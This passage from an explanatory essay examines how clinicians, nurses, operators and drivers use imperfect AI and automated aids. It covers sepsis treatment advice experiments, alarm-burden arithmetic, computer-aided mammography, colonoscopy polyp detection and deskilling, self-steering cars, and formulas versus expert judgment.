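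The experiment itself used only complex cases. Between October and December 2025, 228 American critical care physicians each decided on four to six written cases, which the researchers had adapted from real patients. For each case they picked one of 14 to 16 treatments for the next four hours. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats:

- **Recommended Treatment** showed the single treatment with the lowest estimated death rate.
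- **Options to Consider** showed the two or three treatments with the lowest rates.
- **Options to Avoid** showed between one and three treatments with the highest rates.

Every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice. Five sepsis specialists, who didn't see the system's output, had rated every treatment in advance on a scale from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. These were the results, next to what the physicians would have achieved by always following the advice:

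| Advice | Optimal decisions | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation was wrong about two thirds of the time, yet the physicians who saw it made more optimal decisions than anyone else. They did significantly better than the physicians who saw Options to Avoid, but their lead of 9 percentage points over unaided decisions was not significant after the researchers corrected for comparing several groups at once (*p* = 0.077). A supplementary analysis that allowed for the quality of the advice did find a significant benefit. However, the analysis that Sivaraman and colleagues had preregistered, which used the full seven-point ratings, found only a slight advantage over no advice, well within the range of chance. The experiment shows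 fairly clearly that bad advice in this format did no great harm, but it provides only weak evidence that the advice helped.

### How the physicians repaired bad advice

The physicians would have been at about 47% if they had ignored the recommendation, but they did not ignore it. To see how they responded, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with the amount of fluid on one axis and the use of vasopressors on the other. A treatment was *adjacent* to the recommended one if it matched on one axis and was one step away on the other.

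Physicians who saw the recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% of cases without advice. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, so the physicians were over-relying on the system to some extent. But the share who chose a treatment adjacent to the recommended one fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent treatments were far more often optimal than treatments further away.

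One of the cases was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. When physicians saw the system's recommendation for her, the share who chose to add a vasopressor only if fluid did not work rose by 24 percentage points. The system could not have recommended this, because its twelve combinations included no conditional plans. Across the cases, physicians tended to accept the advice about fluid and change the advice about vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient and then move part of the way towards it.

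The physicians' own comments offer a little support for this. Seven wrote that the system had made them think harder about a case, and five of those had seen the single recommendation. One said it felt as if someone were watching over them and judging the decision.

The researchers had expected the two less directive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving them more room to reason. But physicians who saw several options to consider picked one of them in 38.5% of cases, up from 15.6%, and they didn't follow good lists more readily than poor ones. Some were frustrated by opposing suggestions presented with similar confidence. The list of options to avoid had little effect, because few physicians would have chosen those treatments anyway. But when it wrongly included a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

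The finding about adjacent treatments needs more caution than the main result. Sivaraman and colleagues added that analysis after collecting the data, and with six cases, it compares good and poor advice using only a few patients for each. The finding also depends on where the best treatment lay. A physician who moves halfway towards a recommendation gains if the best treatment is near it, as it often was here, but would lose if the best treatment were at the opposite corner of the grid. The experts' ratings are also only a substitute for the outcome that matters, the patient's survival.

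### Nurses with a misleading one

An experiment at Ohio State University had a much worse outcome. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) proposed a way to test people and AI together before a hospital or an airline uses a system. In their experiment, 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Better performance meant giving high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

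*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which all participants saw a patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The software added either nothing, a percentage for the risk of an emergency, notes that highlighted relevant data, or both the percentage and the notes. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

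Performance can fall by more than 100% only on a scale that goes below zero. Suppose that participants without AI rate their concern about emergencies 4 points higher on average than their concern about other patients. A fall of 100% would remove that gap, and a fall of 120% would put their concern about emergencies 0.8 points lower than their concern about other patients. Morey and colleagues report such reversals, in which participants mistook emergencies for stable patients and vice versa.

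The algorithm did badly on some patients whom participants without AI had assessed easily, and a misleading percentage made participants get those patients wrong as well. Participants and the algorithm had different strengths, which a useful combination needs. But participants couldn't reliably tell when the percentage was wrong, so they lost their advantage over the algorithm on these patients.

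The notes did little to help the professionals. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that performance fell sharply even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The percentage appeared as a solid red bar, which in Rayo's view overwhelmed any effect of the notes. Notes without a percentage had similar but weaker effects, both helpful and harmful.

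### Testing with good, middling and bad output

Morey, Rayo and Woods call their method *joint activity testing*. Researchers choose some cases on which the system does well, some on which it does moderately and some on which it fails. People work through the cases with and without the system, and the researchers compare their results at each level of system performance. The resulting curve shows how much people gain when the system is good and how much they lose when it is bad.

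An average can hide the harm done by wrong advice. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, and the algorithm is at its best for 90 of them and at its worst for the other 10. With a gain of 60% in the good cases and a loss of 108% in the bad ones, both roughly the middle of their reported ranges, the average improvement is 43%. The hospital could report a success even though its staff would be no better than guessing, or slightly worse, at spotting emergencies among the ten. Whether the algorithm is worth using depends on what happens to those ten patients, which the average doesn't measure.

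The same figures give a rough break-even point. If every prediction were either at its best or at its worst, between 59% and 69% of them would have to be at their best for the gains to cancel the losses, depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired. Most real predictions fall in between, so this is an illustration and not a standard for hospitals.

Morey and colleagues say that the method takes considerable planning and expertise, and that it is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm. Most of their earlier tests had only 20 to 30 participants. They also developed the method and are building software for it, so their claim that every test so far has found significant vulnerabilities would be more convincing if other groups had found the same. The basic idea, reporting results separately for good and bad advice, takes little extra work to adopt, and Sivaraman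 and colleagues did much the same in their secondary analysis.

### Why did the physicians cope better?

The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain the results:

| | Sepsis experiment | Ohio State study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 228 critical care physicians, 92% with more than five years in intensive care | 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses |
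| Decision | Choose one of 14 to 16 treatments | Rate concern from 0 to 10 |
| Advice | One or more treatments | A percentage, notes, or both |
| Cases | Complex; unaided physicians chose optimally 47% of the time | A range, including some that participants found easy without AI |
| Main result | An average over all cases | Separate results for the best and the worst predictions |

Neither study properly tested whether experience explains the difference in results. Nearly all the physicians were experienced, and 12 nurses are too few to compare with 450 students. Experience is a plausible explanation, because a physician who has treated hundreds of sepsis patients has a firmer opinion to weigh against the software's advice than an undergraduate does. However, Morey and colleagues argue that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI system's mistakes.

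The form of the advice may matter as much. A treatment has two parts, so a physician can keep the sensible part of a bad recommendation and change the other. A percentage can't be split this way, so a nurse who is rightly worried about a patient and moves halfway towards a false "low risk" ends up with a less accurate estimate.

Poor advice also had less room to worsen the physicians' decisions. It does the most damage when the person would otherwise have been right, and unaided physicians chose a less than optimal treatment in more than half of the sepsis decisions. Some of the nursing cases, by contrast, were easy until nurses saw a misleading percentage. The sepsis experiment therefore can't show how poor advice would affect the routine decisions that physicians usually get right, and Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge this limit for simpler cases.

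The way the results are reported also makes the contrast look larger than it was. The large drop at Ohio State occurred with the most misleading predictions, whereas the 56.3% figure is an average over good and bad recommendations. Both groups moved towards bad advice, since the physicians chose the exact recommended treatment more often whether or not it was good. To know how its own staff would respond, a hospital has to test them on its own cases.

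### Is there a minimum reliability?

Such testing would be less necessary if there were a known level of reliability below which advice does harm, and researchers often cite one. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, combined earlier experiments with imperfect alarms and diagnostic aids. They related each aid's reliability to how much it helped or hurt performance, and the line through the results crossed from harm to benefit at about 70% reliability. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, put the range at 70% to 75%. In their summary, aids below that range may lead to more errors and perhaps to worse performance than having no aid.

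A perfect reasoner would never be worse off for having an unreliable aid, so the threshold describes how people behave. Wickens and Dixon compared a poor aid to a concrete life preserver. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) explains that people in difficulty hold on to it even though they would do better without it. When a task is hard or people have other work to do, following the aid saves effort, and they may follow it even when their own judgment is better.

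A crossing point averaged over many experiments is a useful warning about very poor aids, but it can't show whether a particular aid will help, partly because "70% reliable" can describe very different systems. A system can be right in most cases even though most of its alarms are false, as with the compressor detector.

How useful a given level of accuracy is also depends on the number of possible answers. An aid that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question with equally common answers is no better than a coin toss. The sepsis system was right in 31.8% of decisions, far below the threshold, but it chose from twelve treatments in cases where one to four of the available treatments were optimal. Its advice still contained information, and physicians who saw the single recommendation did no worse than they did without it.

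The threshold depends most on the user. In Campagner and colleagues' analysis, a system for reading heart traces was right 70% of the time. It helped clinicians, who were right only 59% of the time without it. The aid in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment was also right 70% of the time, assuming both answers are equally common and both errors equally bad. It slightly worsened the performance of students, who on the same assumptions were right about 81% of the time on their own.

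Zhang and colleagues tested aids well above and well below the threshold. Students had up to two seconds to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, either alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, or with one that was right 50% of the time. They answered more slowly with the poor aid than with none. The good aid didn't make them significantly faster, although it helped with the difficult shapes when its suggestion was correct. In a second experiment, the aids appeared in random order, which made it harder to learn which one was reliable. Students' performance then depended less on an aid's overall reliability and more on whether its current suggestion was right.

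Zhang and colleagues may have made the good aid look safer than it was by excluding four of the 36 students from the analysis. These students were wrong more than half the time when the good aid misled them on difficult shapes, and the researchers took this as a sign that they weren't paying attention. But a student who trusts a mostly reliable aid too much would produce the same pattern, so the exclusion may have removed some of the strongest cases of over-reliance.

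### How far people fall short with a good aid

Even when an aid passes a threshold, its users may still fall well short of Bartlett and McCarley's ideal combination. Pharmer and colleagues, summarizing that work and later research, report that people depend on an aid more as it becomes more reliable, but not by as much as the extra reliability warrants, so they fall further short of the best possible use of it.

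For example, suppose the same operator, who is right 77% of the time, gets a detector that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the ideal combination of their judgments would be right 93% of the time. An operator who sides with the detector in only half of their disagreements would be right 84% of the time. As in the meta-analysis, the combination does better than the person alone, here by 7 points, but worse than the detector alone, here by 6 points.

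Reports of real behaviour are similar. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with an aid that recommended the correct direction 87% of the time. The students followed it 71% of the time. If they had chosen at random which advice to reject, they would have turned in the correct direction in only about 66% of cases. Rejecting the advice was less safe, because ships passed each other at more than twice the distance when students followed it. Students followed the aid 89% of the time when it recommended turning right, in line with the navigation rules they had learned, but only 63% of the time when it recommended turning left, against those rules.

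*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder task, in which participants moved their own ship around a screen and watched six others to work out which one was hunting or shadowing them. In earlier experiments, people without help had been right about half the time, compared with 8% for guessing. An aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship made participants faster and more accurate, but they still did less well than they could have. According to Patton and colleagues, people with an aid usually do better than people alone but worse than the aid alone. They come closer to the aid's level when the task is hard and the aid is very reliable, but generally don't reach it.

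These experiments gave simplified tasks to students and people recruited online, so the shortfall may be larger or smaller for professionals. Most of the knee radiologists' overrides were mistaken, which shows that professionals can fall short too.

Asking users how much they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they use it well. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people who trusted an aid more were not significantly more likely to rely on it. Changing the aid's reliability affected both trust and reliance, but the effect on trust was more than twice as large. A hospital that improves its software could therefore see a large rise in the trust its staff report and a much smaller change in their decisions.

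## Why can an advisory role add work without improving decisions?

The main argument against the advisory role starts with the time it takes to check advice. If a person has to examine a recommendation as carefully as they would have examined the case without it, the system saves no time. If they accept the recommendation unexamined, the system is making the decision, even though it makes too many mistakes to be openly given that job. Two academics at the Wharton business school call this unexamined acceptance "cognitive surrender", according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. An advisory role is therefore worth having only if checking a recommendation takes much less effort than deciding from scratch and still catches most of the system's errors.

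How serious the problem is depends on what the advice is for. Some aids save work by letting a person skip whatever the software doesn't flag. The system then effectively decides those cases, and nobody looks at an event it wrongly treats as harmless. Other aids add alarms to a search the person still carries out. These always add work, which is justified only if the alarms reveal events the person would have missed.

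### The price of one extra catch

Suppose that a dangerous event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and that a detector catches 90% of the events with a false alarm rate of 5%. A person also looks at every case and catches 80% of the events without help. Assume that the detector is as good at finding the events the person misses as it is at finding the others. These invented numbers give the following result for 100,000 cases:

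| | Events | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Cases with an alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Alarms for events the person would have missed | 18 | – | 18 |

The person receives about 57 alarms for every true one. Most of the true alarms are also superfluous, because the person would have noticed those events anyway. Only 18 of the 5,085 alarms lead to an extra catch, or one in about 280. In general:

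alarms per extra catch = 1 / (predictive value × share of events the person would have missed)

If checking an alarm takes three minutes, one extra catch costs about 14 hours. A hospital might consider that cheap for finding a curable cancer, while a bank wouldn't spend it on finding a mistyped address. The person may also accept some false alarms after checking them, which leads to needless operations or shutdowns. The advice pays when

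*V* > *n* · (*c* + *e* · *W*)

where *V* is the value of an extra catch, *n* the number of alarms per extra catch, *c* the verification cost of one alarm, *e* the share of alarms that lead to a needless action, and *W* the cost of such an action. If no alarm led to a needless action, an extra catch worth 100 hours of staff time would justify spending up to 21 minutes on each alarm. But suppose that 2% of the alarms lead to a needless action that costs ten hours. At three minutes per check, each extra catch then costs about 70 hours, and only 14 of those go on checking.

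The figure of 280 is also optimistic, because it holds only if a person who failed to notice an event will recognise it once the alarm draws attention to it. If they recognise only half of these events, the number of alarms per extra catch doubles. It also doubles if the same events are hard for both the person and the detector, so that the detector finds only 45% of those the person misses.

A detector that raises 57 alarms for every true one can still be useful. Checking all 5,085 alarms takes about 254 hours. If a full examination takes five minutes, a colleague as skilled as the first person could use those hours to re-examine about 3,050 randomly chosen cases. On average, those cases would contain three events, and the colleague would find half an event that the first person had missed. Checking the alarms instead would find 18 missed events. An employer with 254 hours for extra checking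 should therefore use them on the alarms.

### When there is no time for every alarm

Many employers don't have those hours, so the staff check what they can. Designers usually set a detector's threshold to best balance its own detections against false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that this setting is not the best for a detector and a person working together. They modelled an automatic detector in a factory, cockpit or control room, along with the operator who analyses the data when the detector raises an alarm. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with the operator's way of monitoring. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could achieve large gains by adjusting the threshold to the operator's workload.

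The detector from the last example can illustrate this. Suppose that the person has time to check only 1,000 alarms per 100,000 cases and picks them at random when there are more. A higher threshold reduces both true and false alarms, and on the bell-curve model of signal detection theory the results would be:

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarms | Alarms checked | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
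| 5% | 90% | 5,085 | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 2% | 81% | 2,079 | 1,000 | 7.8 |
| 0.9% | 71% | 970 | 970 | 14.3 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 143 | 143 | 8.7 |

Making the detector less sensitive increases the number of extra catches until the person has time for every alarm, at which point there are four times as many. Reducing sensitivity further only causes more events to be missed. An engineer who tested the detector alone might well reject the setting that works best in the plant, because it lowers the detection rate from 90% to 71%.

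The table assumes that people check the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. But after many false alarms, people tend to respond more slowly, check less carefully or ignore alarms altogether, which is called *alarm fatigue*. They can learn this from experience. At the lowest threshold, someone who carefully checks 100 alarms has a 70% chance of finding nothing that they would otherwise have missed, and about a one in six chance that all 100 were false. If they then dismiss every alarm without looking, they will be correct about 98% of the time.

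Systems that produce work can overload people much as systems that produce alarms do. The Straits Times mentions an eight-month study of generative AI at an American technology company, in which higher productivity came with fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions. It also mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. If AI doubles the number of changes, the senior engineers have half as long to check each one unless they give up other work.

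### The first computer aids for mammograms

These problems occurred on a large scale in American breast cancer screening. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration approved software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. A radiologist reviewed the marks and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

Computer-aided detection looked useful in tests on selected images. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test with 19 radiologists and 120 mammograms that had been read as normal at screening. Thirty-one of the women developed cancer before their next screening. The software put an average of 2.8 marks on each case. It marked the right spot in 16 of the 31 cancers, but it also put marks on 73 of the 89 cases without cancer, so radiologists could learn very little from the mere presence of a mark.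 With the software's help, they identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, and recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

In that test, the radiologists made about two extra false recalls for every extra cancer they identified, but a quarter of the women had cancer. In a screening programme where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, the same changes in recall rates would produce about 140 extra false recalls for each extra cancer. This is only a rough guide to real screening, because radiologists had already missed every cancer in the test once.

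Results in clinics were less encouraging. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, an article on a radiology news site, describes a 2007 study led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. His team used records from 43 facilities in three states, including seven that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Radiologists at those seven recalled 13.2% of women after adoption, up from 10.1% before, and biopsies rose by 19.7%. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The team estimated that the software led to about 157 extra recalls for each additional cancer found. However, only 156 of the mammograms after adoption belonged to women with cancer, so the team could have missed a modest improvement in detection.

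The study caused a fierce argument. AuntMinnie reports that Gromet's group found the software helped a single radiologist detect more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. Gromet argued that most American practices could not afford to have two radiologists read every mammogram, and that the software gave patients a comparable benefit.

Later evidence supported the sceptics. Kaiser Permanente Washington's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) reports on a comparison of more than 625,000 digital mammograms, read with or without the software by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The software did not improve any measure of accuracy, either overall or in the subgroups of women examined. By then, radiologists used it for most screening mammograms in the United States, at a cost of more than $400 million a year. Neither the 2007 study nor the 2015 one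 assigned the software at random, so the radiologists and patients in the groups compared may have differed in other ways. Their results also don't apply to newer mammography systems that sort whole cases by risk. But for about fifteen years, American clinics paid for software whose marks took time to check and had no clear benefit for patients.

### When checking is cheaper than searching

The best reply to the argument against advice is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In a colonoscopy, for example, the doctor withdraws a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, some of which are *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The software draws a box around anything on the screen that looks like a polyp. A doctor can easily overlook a small polyp on a moving image, but judging it usually takes only a moment once a box surrounds it.

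*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer prevention, reports that the software adds an average of only 0.15 to 0.57 minutes to the withdrawal of the camera. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compared 12,214 colonoscopies with AI assistance and 5,390 without. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 29.5% of patients with the software and 27.3% without it, or one extra patient per 46 examinations. Together, these results imply 7 to 26 minutes of extra examination for each additional patient found to have an adenoma, compared with 14 hours for each extra catch in the invented example above.

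The extra time is a small part of the burden, however. The review also found that doctors using the software removed 11% to 39% more polyps that could not have become cancerous. Each removal carries a small risk and requires laboratory work. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* likewise says that the 39% increase in removals of one harmless kind of polyp may well matter, whereas the nine extra seconds of examination hardly do.

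The extra detections may also be worth little. In the comparison of some 17,600 colonoscopies, the software mainly helped doctors find very small adenomas. It did not significantly change how often they found advanced ones, which are more dangerous. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths. Even the gain in small adenomas doesn't appear everywhere. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that her unit at Stanford stopped using the software after a three-month trial in which doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with its help and 41.8% without it.

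The advisory role fits tasks in which the answer is hard to find but easy to recognise, and in which people miss things because they didn't look in the right place. A pharmacist, for example, will usually see a misplaced decimal point in a dose as soon as someone points to it. The role fits badly when checking means doing the work again. To check a percentage, the nurses in the Ohio State experiment had to go back to the patient's vital signs and laboratory results and form their own view, which they would have done without the software. The same alarm can also be easy to check in one plant and hard to check in another. An operator who can compare the vibration readings with last week's needs a minute, whereas one who has to stop the compressor and open it has already caused most of the disruption of a false alarm.

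Another way to limit the added work is to raise an alarm only when the evidence is strong. At the highest threshold in the table above, the person gets about 16 alarms per extra catch, which at three minutes each take 50 minutes instead of 14 hours. The main weakness of this approach is that it leaves more than half of the events for the person to find. If the person treats the absence of an alarm as an all-clear and searches less carefully, the benefit can disappear. In the example, this happens once the person's own detection rate falls from 80% to below 65%.

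### Does using an aid weaken the skill to work without it?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate as much of a job as they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill that the operator no longer practises, because the machine does the routine work. Watching a machine that rarely fails is also tiring. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated plants need more training than their predecessors.

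A doctor who receives advice still does the whole job, so the loss of practice should be smaller than for an operator who only watches. Evidence that it might nevertheless be substantial comes from four Polish clinics. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, each with experience of more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies without the software in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. These are the shares of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma:

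| Period | Software | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The same proportional fall would take the person in the earlier example from 80% to 63%, enough to cancel the benefit of the quiet aid.

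The last two rows also raise a problem for evaluating such software. A clinic that compared only those two would credit the software with a gain of 2.9 points. But even with its help, the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before it was introduced, though after adjustment this difference was within the range of chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier trials may therefore have come from a decline in the doctors' unaided work. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors working without the software in each trial had used it before.

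The study can't establish that the software caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, carrying out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The heavier workload or other changes at the clinics could have lowered detection with or without the software, which would also explain why the rate with the software was below the earlier rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how many polyps they find. The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which may partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Detection of advanced adenomas didn't fall.

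A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after its removal. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

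| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software, and after its removal their detection rate was not significantly different from their starting rate. The software took up the experienced doctors' time and attention without improving their results at any point. Pedersen and colleagues report that some of the doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and they recommend that hospitals introducing the software give priority to trainees.

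The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors worked without the software on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the software may reduce attention only while doctors are used to having it. If so, the danger is greatest on a day when the software breaks down, and it passes once doctors have worked without it for a while. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors' colonoscopies in the last phase came, on average, about 17 months after those in the first, and ordinary learning over that time may have hidden a decline. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The question remains open, and a hospital that wants to know should keep measuring its doctors' performance without the software. Airlines take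 a similar precaution by encouraging pilots to fly by hand from time to time.

### Supervising a car that steers itself

Some cars steer and keep their distance from other traffic, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. The software has a substitute role, because it acts without waiting for the driver to decide. But the safety argument is the same as for advice, since a person is supposed to check the system and correct its mistakes.

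The argument against the halfway role is most convincing for steering systems. An alarm signals when a person should check, but a steering system may make a mistake without warning, so the driver has to check it all the time. Watching for a possible collision takes about as much attention as driving, so a driver who does it properly saves some physical effort but very little attention.

Even a driver who is watching may react too late. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second. If an obstacle comes into view 150 metres ahead, a driver who is steering can react within a second and a half, brake hard and stop after about 100 metres. If the software is driving instead, and normally starts to brake 90 metres from an obstacle, a driver who is used to this sees nothing wrong until the car passes that point without slowing. The driver still needs about 100 metres to react and stop,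 but only 90 are left. The driver has to judge whether the software is failing as well as whether there is an obstacle, and that extra judgement uses up the time they needed to stop.

Real drivers make such mistakes often enough for researchers to observe them in small groups. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, according to The Straits Times, almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Because the obstacle was staged, the experiment can't show how often this happens in traffic, or whether assisted drivers crash more than others overall. Crash records are also hard to interpret, because drivers tend to use steering assistance on motorways, which have fewer crashes per kilometre than other roads, and many of the same cars have automatic emergency braking, which doesn't depend on the driver's supervision. A fair comparison would need similar cars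 on similar roads, some with steering assistance on and others with it off.

### Responsibility without control

If such a car hits something, the driver is likely to get the blame, because watching the road was the driver's job. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact. Similarly, the person in a highly automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, Elish writes in a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times. She adds that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

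An advisory role can easily leave a person blamed for a mistake that their workload made likely. If only one in 57 alarms is true and a worker has time to check a fifth of them, the worker will sooner or later dismiss a true one. The accident report will record that the system gave a correct warning and the worker ignored it. It probably won't mention the 56 false alarms, or that nobody could have checked them all. The employer may retrain or fire the worker but leave the alarm threshold and staffing unchanged, so the next worker will have the same problem.

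The threat of blame can also make decisions worse before any accident happens. A radiologist who overrules a mark that turns out to be cancer has to explain why, while one who recalls a healthy woman rarely has to explain anything. The safest course for the radiologist is then to recall a woman whenever there is any doubt, even if the radiologist would have been confident without the software. In a chemical plant, an operator with the same fear would stop the compressor at every alarm. Every false alarm would then stop the compressor, just as if the software controlled the switch, and each stop would also have to wait for the operator.

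## What does the person add when the system is more accurate on average?

The compressor detector makes too many mistakes to control the switch. A harder case is a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it advises, but whose mistakes nobody can predict. Suppose a program for reading chest X-rays is right in 95% of cases and a hospital's radiologists are right in 92%. The program's errors follow no known pattern, and a few are errors no radiologist would make. The hospital can let the program decide and accept those errors, or it can leave the final decision to the radiologists, who would then have to improve on a program that is right more often than they are.

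### Clinical and statistical prediction

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction, a clerk enters the facts into a formula whose weights come from the outcomes of past cases. In the roughly 20 comparisons available at the time, the formulas did at least as well as the experts.

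Later research mostly supported this. In a preface added in 1996, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). The formula's advantage is typically modest. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the most stringent set of comparisons.

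In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout draw from this record the rule that formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts do when both use the same evidence. But experts sometimes have evidence that the formula doesn't use. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the 90%. The formula takes no account of broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it contained none.

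### How many exceptions can a person afford?

The broken leg is a convincing reason to overrule the formula because the fact is certain and its effect is obvious. Most reasons for overruling a formula are weaker. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, and 10 of its 100 errors involve something as clear as a broken leg. A person who overrules it only in those 10 cases raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. But suppose the person also overrules it in 40 other cases, because the professor looked tired or had seen a film the day before. If the formula is right in 90% of those cases too, the person corrects 4 errors and creates 36 new ones. Accuracy falls to 87.8%, below the formula's 90% on its own. At that rate, overruling the formula in more than about 12 of these other cases would cancel the gain from the 10 clear ones.

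Letting a person overrule the system therefore improves accuracy only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong, which was not true of the radiologists reading knee scans. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, the share of overrides that must be right changes. For example, if a plant loses 20 days of production when a compressor is wrecked and one day when it is stopped, operators who stop it without an alarm save production on average as long as more than one such stop in 20 finds a failing bearing. Operators who keep it running despite an alarm must be right more than 19 times in 20. The plant might reasonably let operators overrule the detector only to stop the compressor.

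### Radiologists with AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how professionals use an AI system that is more accurate than most of them. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of one kind of abnormality in the lungs and another around the heart. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers.

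The predictions came from CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that uses only the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. By that measure, the system was more accurate than 78% of the participants. An ideal combination of the system's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

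The system's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the radiologists moved their estimates 18% closer to the system's and took slightly longer over each case. The clinical history, which the system didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average hides gains and losses that cancel out. Predictions helped when the system was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the following model to the radiologists' estimates, using the logarithm of the odds:

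reported log odds = *b* · (evidence from the AI) + *d* · (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

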